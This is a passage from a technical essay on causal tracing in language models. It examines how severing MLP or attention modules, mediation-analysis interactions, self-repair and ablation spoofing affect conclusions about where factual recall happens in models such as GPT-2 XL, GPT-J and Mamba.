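Severing also works on models that are not transformers. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, applied it to Mamba-2.8b, a recurrent language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Each layer of Mamba has one block, which adds a single output $o$ to the stream:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + o_i^{(l)}, \qquad o_i^{(l)} = W_o^{(l)}\left(s_i^{(l)} \otimes g_i^{(l)}\right)$$

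The vector $s$ brings in information from earlier tokens, much as attention does. The vector $g$ is a gate that the block computes from the token's own state, so it is the closest thing to an MLP module. The block multiplies the two vectors element by element and passes the result through the matrix $W_o$.

Sen Sharma and colleagues tested 400 facts, freezing $s$, $g$ or $o$ at one token and restoring a clean state there. They corrupted each prompt by swapping its subject. For example, replacing Michael Jordan with Pelé in "Michael Jordan professionally played" changes the answer from basketball to soccer. Because this method adds no random noise, the loss of effect they found in the early layers can't be a by-product of such noise.

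At the last subject token, freezing any of the three significantly reduced the effect of states below about layer 27. Freezing $o$ reduced it most, followed by $g$ and then $s$. Sen Sharma and colleagues concluded that Mamba doesn't divide the work between its components as cleanly as a transformer does. The block's structure partly explains this. Since $o$ depends on the product of $s$ and $g$, holding either factor at its corrupted value also disrupts $o$. Freezing $o$ would be expected to have the largest effect, because $o$ is everything the block adds to the stream and freezing it resembles freezing attention and MLP together in a transformer.

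The division between layers was much clearer. States up to layer 46 had a strong effect only at the last subject token. After layer 46, restoring the last token of the prompt brought back the full clean probability. In layers 47 to 50, the effect at that token depended heavily on $s$ and $o$. Sen Sharma and colleagues ran the same experiments on Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size, and found a less sharp division.

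### Newer models

A brief search found no severed-module experiments on models from 2025 or 2026. Ordinary causal tracing has continued and gives some reason to expect similar results.

The broadest recent evidence comes from *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, which covers LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. A diffusion language model fills in masked words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. In all four models, restoring windows of module outputs points to MLP modules in the early and middle layers at the last subject token. The peaks are weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even for facts on which the paired models were equally confident. Knocking out MLP modules points to the same region. The best layers to edit overlapped with the traced layers but did not match them exactly, so the study chose which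 layers to edit by measuring editing performance directly.

Qwen2.5-7B and Dream also show a second, smaller effect from attention in the early layers. In 2022, researchers found a similar effect in GPT-J and severed the attention modules to check whether it mattered for recall. The account of the two newer models doesn't describe a comparable check.

*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) extends tracing to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their MLP modules, called experts, for each token. It replaces corrupted components with clean ones and measures the model's preference for the true object over a false one, for example "Virginia" over "Milan" as the location of Virginia State Route 33. Restoring a state could change which experts process the token as well as what they compute. Freezing the combined MLP output would remove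 both effects, so separating them would require an extra step.

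## How much of the pattern follows from the way the graph is cut?

In both GPT models, severing the MLP modules opened a gap that closed at higher layers, while severing attention changed little. Part of this pattern follows from the equations alone and would appear in almost any transformer whose MLP modules at that token affect the answer.

### Why the gap closes

Freezing an MLP module can change the restored run only if the module comes after the restored layer. The higher that layer, the fewer such modules remain. When the last layer is restored, none remain, so the gap is zero whatever the model has learned.

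At a subject token the gap reaches zero one layer earlier. If the experimenter restores "le" after layer 47 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers (counting from 1), only the MLP module in layer 48 is left to freeze. Its output goes into the final state of "le", which does not affect any other token. The highest MLP module at "le" that can produce a gap is therefore the one in layer 47.

Wei, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective*, severed modules in GPT-2 XL after adding noise to the words that express the relation instead of the subject. In the higher layers the effect seemed not to depend on the MLP modules, and they suggested that these modules might have unintended side effects. Side effects aren't needed to explain this, because a state restored near the top has few MLP modules left above it to sever.

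The layer where the gap closes is informative because the equations don't determine it. If the gap closes at a layer where the restored state still has a large effect, that effect no longer depends on the MLP modules above it. Meng and colleagues found this transition in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL.

Even a gradual transition doesn't show that some layers are special. Suppose that each of the first 40 MLP modules at the subject token contributed 0.2 points to an intact effect of 8 points. In the severed graph, restoring a state after layer 10 would recover 2 points, after layer 20 it would recover 4, and after layer 30 it would recover 6. The low layers would lose most of their effect and the high layers would keep most of theirs, which fits the published verbal description. The GPT-J results are harder to explain this way, because an even spread would make the gap between the intact and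 severed effects shrink from the first layer on, whereas Meng and colleagues reported a large gap that diminishes after layer 8. For GPT-2 XL, the case against an even spread depends on the shape of a bar chart.

### One gap, several modules

Each point on the severed curve reflects the combined effect of severing all the MLP modules above the restored layer. In a hypothetical five-layer model where attention at the end of the prompt reads the subject token only in layer 5, the subject token's MLP module in that layer can't affect the prediction.

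| State restored after | Frozen MLP modules that can matter | Intact effect | Severed effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | layers 2, 3 and 4 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Layer 2 | layers 3 and 4 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Layer 3 | layer 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Layer 4 | none | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The gap is largest after layer 1 because the most modules are frozen there. A rule that picks the layers with the largest gap will therefore tend to pick low layers, wherever the important modules are.

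Differences between neighbouring rows look more useful. The gap falls by 3 points between layers 2 and 3, so one might credit the MLP module in layer 3 with 3 points. But the two severed runs differ in more than that module's output. If the experimenter restores the state after layer 2, the state after layer 3 contains a frozen MLP output and a recomputed attention output. If the experimenter restores it after layer 3, both outputs have their clean values. The difference between the two states is

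$$h_i^{(3)} - \hat h_i^{(3)} = \left(m_i^{(3)} - m_{i*}^{(3)}\right) + \left(a_i^{(3)} - \hat a_i^{(3)}\right)$$

The second bracket is generally not zero, because the recomputed attention output draws on subject tokens that are still noisy.

In models where later tokens read the subject at every layer, restoring the subject's state after layer 2 lets them read a clean state in layer 3, while restoring it after layer 3 is too late for that. The severed effect can therefore fall from one layer to the next even if the MLP module in between contributes to the answer. Restoring later also misses that clean read in the intact model, so comparing changes in the gap between the intact and severed effects removes some of this distortion. The distortion would cancel exactly only if the effects added up, which in a transformer they generally don't.

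Modules that work in sequence cause a worse problem, because neighbouring differences attribute the whole effect to the last module that the answer needs. Suppose the MLP module in layer 2 recognises the name, the one in layer 3 recalls the city, and the one in layer 4 converts the city into a form that attention can copy. The severed effects would be 0, 0, 0 and 8. The whole rise comes at layer 4, although the answer depends equally on all three modules and the recall happens in layer 3.

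Different pairs of curves can also produce the same gap. Intact effects of 8, 8, 6 and 2 with severed effects of 1, 3, 4 and 2 give the same gaps as the table. Here the gap closes partly because attention has already copied most of the needed information to the later tokens, so even the intact effect is small by layer 4. Finding the layer where recall is complete therefore requires both curves.

Gupta and colleagues had a further practical reason not to rely on a single peak. When they corrupted the object of a sentence in GPT-2 XL, the effect had a small early peak before the main one, so they added the first layers to their search. Their best edit at the object on that dataset changed layers 3 to 5. (Success in editing is a separate test, so this doesn't prove that those layers held the information.)

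### What freezing attention removes

Severing MLP modules and severing attention remove very different amounts of clean information, which limits the attention result's use as a control. If severing MLP modules opens a gap and severing attention doesn't, the gap may reflect that difference rather than something specific to MLP modules.

An MLP module reads only its own token. Once the experimenter has restored that token, the module has a mostly clean input, so freezing the module replaces a mostly clean output with a corrupted one. Attention at "le" also reads "The", "Space" and "Need", which restoring "le" can't change. "The" was never corrupted, and "Space" and "Need" are as noisy in the restored run as in the corrupted run.

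An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from each token's state. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines the weight $\alpha$, and the value $v$ is the content that the head passes on. For one head, the change that freezing removes at token $i$ is

$$\hat a_i - a_{i*} = \sum_{t<i}\left(\hat\alpha_{it} - \alpha_{it*}\right)v_{t*} + \left(\hat\alpha_{ii}\hat v_i - \alpha_{ii*}v_{i*}\right)$$

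All the values in the sum come from the corrupted run. Attention can weight the earlier tokens differently in the restored run, but it can't bring in any newly clean content from them. The only clean content comes from the token itself, in the last bracket.

So attention can be essential at this token without producing any gap. In another toy model, attention in layer 1 gathers the three pieces of a name at its last token. The MLP module in layer 2 then adds the city if all three are there, and attention in layer 3 copies the city to the end of the prompt.

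| State restored at the last subject token | Intact graph | MLP severed | Attention severed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model can't answer without attention in layer 1, yet severing attention makes no difference in any row. A state restored after layer 1 already contains the complete name. If the state is restored before layer 1, attention would have to gather the other two pieces of the name from noisy tokens, so the model doesn't recover the answer even in the intact graph.

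The severed graph also leaves attention untouched at the end of the prompt, where it had its largest effect in GPT-2 XL.

The comparison can still be defended, because restoring a token changes its own query, key and value. The clean query could draw different information from "The" or from any undamaged words before the subject. An attention head could also attend mainly to "le" itself and convert the clean encoding of the name directly into the city. In either case, severing attention would open a gap. The absence of a gap is therefore evidence against attention being where the model recalls the fact once the name is complete, but not against attention being how the name is completed. Meng and colleagues drew roughly this narrower conclusion for GPT-J.

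Severing attention does produce a gap in some settings. Wei and colleagues corrupted the relation and found a clear difference when they severed attention in layers 10 to 20 of GPT-2 XL. They concluded that attention modules there help to store relations. The position of the corrupted words could also explain the gap. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the relation comes after the subject, so attention at the relation's last token can read the uncorrupted subject. That token is also the end of the prompt, where attention has to fetch information about the subject in any case. How much of the result this explains depends on how many of their 1,207 statements put the relation last.

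ATLAS, the question-answering model that Farahani and Johansson studied, also differs in that its encoder lets each token attend to tokens on both sides. Restoring one token can therefore change its neighbours, and attention can carry those changes back to it in a later layer. Freezing attention at that token removes this feedback, which doesn't exist in GPT-2 or GPT-J. This may be one reason severing attention had a visible effect in ATLAS.

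### Sequential and parallel layers

The attention results for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J are less similar than they look, because an MLP module reads the attention output of its own layer in GPT-2 but not in GPT-J. When a state is restored after layer $l$ in GPT-J, the MLP module in layer $l+1$ reads only that state, so its output is exactly the clean output whether or not attention is severed. In GPT-2, the corresponding module reads the restored state plus the attention output, which is frozen when attention is severed, so severing can change the module's output. Any attention gap in GPT-2 therefore includes effects that pass through an MLP module in the same layer.

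The difference is small if one only counts connections. With 32 layers above the restored state, GPT-2 has 528 pairs in which an attention output can reach an MLP module at the same token, and a parallel model of the same depth would have 496. The lack of an attention gap in GPT-2 XL covers the 32 extra pairs, but the GPT-J result can't, because GPT-J is a parallel model and doesn't have them.

The arrangement also affects the MLP gap. In GPT-2, attention carries noise from the earlier subject tokens into the first MLP module above the restored state, even in the intact graph. In GPT-J, this noise can't reach an MLP module until the next layer. The sizes of the two models' gaps would therefore not be directly comparable even if the models had the same depth.

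### Experiments that would separate the causes

To deal with pooling, the experimenter can keep the restored state fixed and vary which modules are frozen. For example, one could restore the state after layer 5 and freeze only the MLP modules in layers 6 to 10, then repeat with layers 11 to 15. Both runs freeze the same number of modules, so the gap can't shrink just because fewer are frozen. In the example where three modules work in sequence, restoring the state after layer 1 and freezing any one of them would reduce the effect to 0, so the test would detect all three. Real models may need wide windows of frozen modules, because single modules have had so little effect.

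The experimenter can test attention more fairly by restoring all the subject's tokens after the same layer, then freezing modules only at the last subject token. Attention there would read a clean name, so freezing it would remove the whole difference between its clean and corrupted outputs. In the toy model with the three-piece name, restoring all three embeddings gives a score of 1 in the intact graph and 0 with attention severed, which reveals the gathering step. Prompts with a one-token subject allow a similar test with the original procedure, because everything before the subject is already clean.

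A simpler check, which needs no new intervention, is to measure how far the attention outputs and the MLP outputs at the token each move from their corrupted values in the intact restored run. If the attention outputs hardly move, freezing them could have had little effect. If they move about as much as the MLP outputs, the lack of an attention gap is much stronger evidence.

The link between attention and MLP within a GPT-2 layer can also be tested separately. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024), which studies small transformers, splits an MLP module's response to a corrupted input into the part that comes directly from the input and the part that arrives through attention. To apply the same split here, the experimenter adds the frozen attention output to the stream but gives the MLP module the recomputed output, then swaps the two in a second run. Any difference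 between the runs shows which route matters.

It would also help to run the severed experiment on a task other than factual recall. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) traced determiner-noun agreement ("this book" but "these books"). Restoring MLP outputs had its strongest effect in layers 30 to 35, above the attention peak at about layer 25, so the usual order of early MLP and late attention didn't hold. If the MLP gap for agreement closed in the same middle layers as it does for facts, the transition would probably reflect general processing at the token. If it closed clearly later, that would be evidence that the transition's position depends on what the model is computing.

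## Is the gap between the two graphs the effect of the severed modules?

The gap is the effect of the later MLP outputs in a run where the clean state is also present. Without the clean state, the same outputs may have a much smaller or much larger effect than the gap suggests. Measuring that effect requires a fourth run, and the results described so far for the severed experiments don't include one.

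### The fourth run

Let $Y(r, m)$ be the probability of the right answer. Set $r = 1$ if the experimenter restores the clean state at the last subject token, and $r = 0$ if that state stays noisy. Set $m = 1$ if the later MLP outputs at that token have the values they take in the restored run in the intact graph, and $m = 0$ if they have their corrupted-run values. Then $Y(0,0)$ is the corrupted run, $Y(1,1)$ is the restored run in the intact graph, and $Y(1,0)$ is the restored run in the severed graph.

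To measure $Y(0,1)$, the experimenter records the MLP outputs at "le" during the intact restored run. They then start a new run from the same noise and insert those outputs at "le" without restoring anything. The gain over the corrupted run is the MLP-only effect.

Suppose model A gives $Y(0,0) = 0.1$, $Y(1,0) = 0.3$, $Y(0,1) = 0.2$ and $Y(1,1) = 0.8$. Model B also gives 0.1 in the corrupted run, but 0.8 in each of the other three.

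| Quantity | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact effect | $Y(1,1) - Y(0,0)$ | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Severed effect | $Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)$ | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Gap | $Y(1,1) - Y(1,0)$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| MLP-only effect | $Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)$ | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Interaction effect | $Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) - Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)$ | 0.4 | −0.7 |

In both models, the gap is the sum of the last two rows:

$$\text{gap} = \text{MLP-only effect} + \text{interaction effect}$$

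Model A could arise if the MLP modules write the city, but attention at the end of the prompt copies it only when "le" also carries a signal that the name is complete. The restored state supplies that signal, so neither the modules nor the restored state has much effect alone. In model B, the restored state already contains the city and the later MLP modules write it again. One copy is enough, so removing either copy changes nothing. A researcher who saw only the gap of 0 would conclude that these modules don't matter, although they restore 0.7 by themselves.

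The 0.4 in model A depends on the state and the MLP outputs jointly, so the order in which they are added determines which of them it is attributed to. If the state is added first, it contributes 0.2 and the MLP outputs then contribute 0.5. If the MLP outputs are added first, they contribute 0.1 and the state then contributes 0.6. Severing always adds the state first, so it attributes the whole interaction to the MLP modules.

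The three-layer toy model from earlier has no interaction. Inserting the MLP output (0, 1) into its corrupted run gives a score of 1, which equals the gap. Whether GPT-2 XL has an interaction is unknown. In the closest published result, Meng and colleagues restored ten clean MLP outputs without restoring the state, and gained 6.6 points. So MLP outputs at the last subject token can have a sizeable effect on their own. But those outputs came from the clean run and covered only ten layers, and there is no numerical severed effect to compare with the gain, so the interaction can't be calculated from these results.

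### What mediation analysis calls these quantities

If the restored state corresponds to the drug in Pearl's example and the later MLP outputs to the aspirin, the severed effect is the natural direct effect and the MLP-only effect is the natural indirect effect. The gap is the total effect minus the natural direct effect. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* notes that Robins and Greenland defined this quantity separately from the natural indirect effect, under the name "total indirect effect".

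The distinction matters a great deal for a patient Pearl describes, who takes aspirin only when he is on a drug that works only with aspirin. If his aspirin is held at its untreated level of zero, the drug does nothing, so the natural direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone doesn't help him either, the natural indirect effect is also zero. Yet he recovers when he takes the drug, because he then takes both. The entire effect is an interaction between the two, but a gap computed by subtraction would assign all of it to the aspirin.

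Other studies of language models use the same subtraction. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) calculated a module's indirect effect as its total effect minus its direct effect. They swapped internal activations between prompts that told a model to answer as different kinds of student. In Llama 3.2 1B, the early MLP modules changed the answers but had no direct effect on the output, so their influence must pass through later layers. That conclusion holds whether or not there is an interaction, but the subtraction can't show what the later layers would do on their own.

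### Path-specific effects in a system that can be rerun

In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) asked when controlled experiments can reveal a path-specific effect, the kind that the severed graph measures by blocking some links and leaving the others open. In their example, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches, and everything except the headaches affects survival directly. If a researcher wants the effect of AZT on survival when patients take only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT, each patient's pneumonia must have two values, one with AZT for its direct effect on survival and one without AZT for its effect on the antibiotics. No experiment shows both values for one patient, even if treatment is randomised. Experiments can reveal the corresponding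 effect for painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

In general, the effect can't be identified if some variable $W$ responds to the treatment through open links and then influences the outcome through both an open path and a blocked one. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) calls this situation a "recanting witness". It sets out a theory of mediation that avoids combining values from two different worlds, and the recanting witness is the case where that theory and the older one differ.

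The severed graph contains many recanting witnesses. For example, after the clean state is restored at layer 15, the attention output at "le" in layer 16 changes in response. This new output reaches later tokens through an open path, but the path through the MLP modules at "le" is blocked, so those modules behave as though the output still had its corrupted value. In a study of patients, an effect with this structure could not be identified.

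This causes no difficulty in a network, because the experimenter can rerun the prompt with the same noise and insert each value where it belongs. Unmeasured common causes are not a problem either, because the input, the weights and the noise determine every value. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) points out that researchers know a network's causal structure with complete certainty, can read all its variables and can intervene as often as they like. The experimenter can therefore measure all four values of $Y(r, m)$ for every prompt and noise draw.

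Rerunning the network doesn't make the effects add up, though. In model A, exact measurements still leave 0.4 that depends on both parts together.

### How large the interaction can be

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of this problem. It compares two ways of measuring a component's importance. Denoising inserts the component's clean output into the corrupted run, while noising inserts its corrupted output into the clean run. Many researchers had treated both as estimates of the same indirect effect.

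Write $a$ for the clean prompt, $a'$ for the corrupted one and $M$ for the component. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derived that denoising measures what they call the pure indirect effect (PIE):

$$\text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

Noising measures the same effect plus an interaction (INT):

$$Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}$$

The interaction is between the component and its bypass, meaning everything that carries information around it. In a transformer every component has a bypass, because the residual connection runs past each module. The total effect then has three parts, the third being the pure direct effect (PDE) through the bypass:

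$$\text{TE} = \text{PIE} + \text{PDE} + \text{INT}$$

With the restored state as the treatment, model A gives 0.7 = 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4.

(The names are confusing here. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use "natural indirect effect" for the noising quantity, whereas Pearl used it for the one they call pure.)

Severing is a noising experiment inside the restored run, so the gap includes the interaction between the severed modules and the rest of that run. The indirect effect in ordinary causal tracing doesn't include the interaction between the restored state and the rest of a clean run, because ordinary tracing is a denoising experiment.

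Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derived a limit on the size of the interaction:

$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\;\|\delta_B\|\;\max_{z \in P}\|\nabla^2\Psi(z)\|$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ is the change in its bypass. The last factor is the greatest curvature of the output measure $\Psi$, as a function of the residual stream $z$, over the region $P$ that the four runs span. The interaction is zero if either change is zero. It is also zero if the rest of the model is affine (linear plus a constant) over $P$, because the curvature is then zero.

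Their proof covers a single component, but the same calculation works for a severed graph. The answer's probability is a smooth function of the restored state and the frozen outputs, so the interaction is limited by how far each of them moves and how much the function curves. In causal tracing the interaction could be large, because heavy noise on the subject puts the clean and corrupted states far apart. Some interaction can also come just from measuring the effect in probabilities, which are a curved function of the model's raw scores. But the formula gives only an upper limit, and the interaction in GPT-2 XL could be much smaller.

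Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same dependence on distance. They ranked all the attention heads in GPT-2 small by denoising and by noising, then calculated the correlation between the rankings. It was 0.996 on a grammar task where the corruption changed one word from singular to plural. On a task about names, it was 0.919 when the corruption only swapped the names, but 0.509 when it replaced all of them. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with all the names replaced was 0.15. They also moved the inserted output of each of six heads gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one, and the average interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

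The affine exception helps explain why the problem rarely appears in artificial test models. Tracr, which compiles programs into transformer weights, stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so changes to different variables usually add. Of 129 models compiled with Tracr, 99 had essentially no interaction for any component on any pair of inputs. A severing procedure that gives the right answer on these models could still mislead on a trained one.

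### Why removing the interaction doesn't solve the problem

An obvious response is to switch from noising to denoising, which leaves out the interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this on the name task (indirect object identification), in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the name that occurs only once. Earlier researchers had identified 26 heads in GPT-2 small that do this and worked out the roles of most of them by removing heads both singly and in groups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could therefore check the two rankings against these findings.

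They used 1,000 pairs of prompts and measured the score of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Each method missed a different kind of head:

| Head | Role | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | copies the right name to the output | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| L5H5 | helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |

Noising makes L9H9 look minor, because other heads can produce much of the same result. Denoising makes L5H5 look useless, because detecting a repeated name helps only if later heads also receive the rest of the clean prompt. In a ranking of the heads by denoising, eight of the nine heads that support this detection dropped out of the top 26.

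These are averages, and results vary widely between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts was larger than its mean.

Making the two prompts more alike also reduces the interaction. When the names were swapped, the two rankings nearly agreed, but all four of the circuit's induction heads, including L5H5, fell outside the top 26 under noising. The swapped prompt still repeats a name, so these heads probably detect little difference between the prompts.

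Treating many components as one unit includes their interactions in the measured effect. Removing the circuit's 26 heads lowered the score difference by 4.75, while removing all 144 of the model's heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit helped when the circuit was working, but pushed the model towards the wrong name when the circuit was removed.

The closest evidence for MLP modules comes from a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Counting layers from 0, removing the MLP module in layer 1 lowered the score by 0.374, and removing the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops. The two modules partly duplicate each other's function, so each matters more when the other is missing. Other pairs, such as those in layers 0 and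 1, depend on each other, and removing both lowers the score by less than the sum.

A severed graph in GPT-2 XL can freeze 30 or more MLP modules at once, and the gap includes all of their interactions. Testing every combination of 32 modules would take more than four billion runs for each prompt. Reporting the MLP-only effect instead of the gap would avoid the interaction, but in model A it would also leave out most of the effect the modules contribute to. Weaker noise would reduce the interaction, but there would also be less lost probability to recover.

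Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend measuring and reporting the interaction. For a severed graph, this takes one extra run per restored state, to get $Y(0,1)$. A large positive interaction would mean the MLP modules depend on the clean state for their effect, and a large negative one would mean the two can replace each other.

### Why one token's state is not a complete cut

In the intact graph, the interaction between a restored state and everything else would disappear if nothing else carried information about the subject. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) defines a cut as a set of states that completely determines the output, given only things that are the same in both runs, such as the weights. The paper calls two kinds of cut complete: all the tokens' states after a single layer, and the last token's state after the last layer. Copying either from the clean run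 gives exactly the total effect.

The state of "le" after layer 15 doesn't qualify, because later modules also read the still-noisy states of other tokens. Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example from Qwen2.5-0.5B, using two film reviews that differed in an adjective and a verb. Copying either word's state at layer 2 moved the answer only about half as far as copying the whole layer.

A partial cut can also produce more than the total effect. In Pythia-410m, copying the states of the adjective and the verb produced 120.3% of the total effect at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15. Mixing the two runs moved the answer further than switching completely to the other input. This happened in only one of seven models, but it shows that the total effect is not an upper limit on one token's indirect effect. IE/TE is therefore not strictly a share, and neither is the gap divided by TE.

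Severing changes which restored states are enough to determine the output. Suppose the experimenter restores all the tokens after layer 15 but keeps the later MLP outputs at "le" frozen. The model generally won't reproduce the clean run, because the frozen outputs still carry information from the corrupted run, and the output depends on them as well as on the restored layer. This version of the experiment would still be useful, since the intact run would exactly match the clean run and the gap would measure the effect of corrupting the MLP modules in an otherwise clean computation. This version would also have its own interaction, between the frozen outputs and a bypass that is now clean at every token.

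### Self-repair

Redundancy like model B's can exist before any intervention. It can also appear in response to one, when later modules change their outputs and so make up for a damaged earlier module. This is called self-repair, and it is a form of interaction because the later modules' contributions depend on the earlier one's output.

McGrath and colleagues measured how replacing one module's output changes what the other modules contribute to the answer. They used a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model and 1,209 factual prompts from CounterFact. At the last token of each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP module with outputs from 15 other prompts. They calculated how much each remaining module contributed directly to the score of the model's original top answer, before and after the replacement.

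In one example, disabling the attention module in layer 18 made the one in layer 20 contribute more than before. Researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLP modules, which normally lowered the score of the top answer, lowered it less when the attention module that had promoted the answer was disabled. At the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, the attention and MLP responses together made up for about 70% of the lost score. For damage in the early layers, attention did more of the repair, whereas at layer 23 of 32 nearly all of it came from MLP modules.

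The second mechanism can occur without a backup module. Suppose one module adds 1.0 to the answer's score and a later module responds by subtracting 0.7. Disabling the first module also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied individual attention heads on ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They defined self-repair as the change in the right token's score when a head is disabled, minus the change in the head's own direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They measured this on one million tokens for each head in Pythia-1B, and also tested several other models. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes the score rose after they disabled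 a useful head.

Part of the effect occurs without any response from an attention or MLP module. Before the final prediction, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head's output often makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains, including other evidence for the right token. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as rough. This compensation persists when every later module is frozen and only the scaling factor can change. They also found that a few neurons often accounted for much of the MLP modules' compensation. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last MLP module made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of the cases examined.

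More recently, Vaidyanathan and colleagues re-examined the "backup" heads in GPT-2 small, which earlier researchers had identified as taking over when the main name-copying heads were removed. The effect of one backup head, L10H2, rose as expected, from 0.05 to 0.31, after the main heads were removed. But three of the four backup heads that most resemble the main ones had about the same effect with or without the main heads. A head can therefore overlap with others without compensating for their removal.

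*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studies damage to the input, which is closer to causal tracing. To test the role of attention, it runs a model on corrupted text and makes four, six or all eight heads in one layer attend equally to the current and earlier tokens. These heads still pass on information from those tokens, so the test targets how selectively they attend. Freezing an attention output, as in the severed graph, removes both this selectivity and any new content.

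### Which repair the severed graph blocks

Freezing all the later MLP modules at "le" has an advantage over freezing a small group, because no module can then compensate for another. If the experimenter freezes only the modules in layers 16 to 20, those in layers 21 and above can still compensate, and the gap may be small even though the frozen modules are important. An experiment that freezes only a few layers would need to check for this.

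The paths that severing leaves open can still compensate for the severed modules. Attention at "le" and at later tokens can change in response to what is missing, and the MLP modules at later tokens can retrieve the city. The rescaling before each attention module and before the final prediction also changes with the altered streams.

If these routes become more active only after severing, the gap understates what the MLP modules at "le" contribute in the intact graph. Suppose their outputs normally account for 0.6 of the answer's probability, and the later tokens make up for half of that when those outputs are missing. The gap would then be 0.3. McGrath and colleagues' figure of 70% can't be used to correct for this, because they measured raw scores and damaged one module at a time, at the end of the prompt, not at the subject.

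Freezing also stops the MLP modules at "le" from suppressing what earlier modules wrote. If some add 0.6 and others subtract 0.2, the gap reflects the net 0.4. The gap could be negative if suppression outweighs the rest. McGrath and colleagues found suppression at the last token of the prompt, but it's unclear whether MLP modules do the same at the subject.

The four values of $Y(r, m)$ can't distinguish self-repair from redundancy that was already there, because both can produce model B's numbers. To tell them apart, one can compare the later tokens' modules in the intact and severed runs, as McGrath and colleagues did for single layers. If an MLP module at "downtown" added little evidence for "Seattle" in the intact run but a lot in the severed one, that would point to self-repair. If it added the same amount in both, the model was already computing the city in two places. One can test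 the scaling factors separately by holding them at their intact-run values while severing and checking whether the gap grows. Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing them because some apparent repair may only be a by-product of internal states that no ordinary input would produce.

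## How do the corruption and the measure of effect change the result?

In a severed experiment, the corruption sets the baseline for every effect and also determines the frozen outputs. Ordinary causal tracing has no frozen outputs, so a robustness check on ordinary tracing doesn't necessarily apply to the severed graph.

### What the frozen outputs add

Replacing a component's output can hurt a model in two ways, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information the model needed. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different one or can conflict with what the rest of the model has computed.

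Suppose the experimenter corrupts the Space Needle prompt by replacing the subject with "The Louvre". The frozen outputs of the severed MLP modules then do not promote "Seattle" and may also promote "Paris". In the table below, the MLP modules add 2 to the logit of whichever city belongs to the subject they processed. (A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities.) The rest of the model contributes equally to the two cities' logits, and the example ignores all other tokens.

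| MLP outputs at the subject | Logit of "Seattle" | Logit of "Paris" | Probability of "Seattle" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed from the clean state | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | none |
| Frozen at a neutral value | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Frozen at their values for the Louvre | 0 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.76 |

Half of the last gap comes from the added support for Paris.

Outputs computed under noise may still favour a wrong city, even though the noise doesn't correspond to any particular one. In Arora's corrupted run on the Space Needle, the most likely tokens were still cities, so the frozen outputs could favour Los Angeles under one draw of noise and San Francisco under another. Averaging over draws wouldn't remove this effect, because support for any other city lowers Seattle's probability.

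To estimate how much spoofing matters, Li and Janson replaced single attention heads and MLP modules in GPT-2 small with the constant that hurt the model least. On a task that involves completing a sentence with the right name, the constant caused 17.7% as much loss, for the median component, as inserting the component's output from a random other prompt. They attribute all the remaining loss to spoofing. When the inserted output came from the same sentence with different names, the constant caused 88.9% as much loss, so a closely matched prompt added little misleading information, though it can also leave in useful information about the original prompt. These figures are for single components, whereas a severed graph can freeze dozens.

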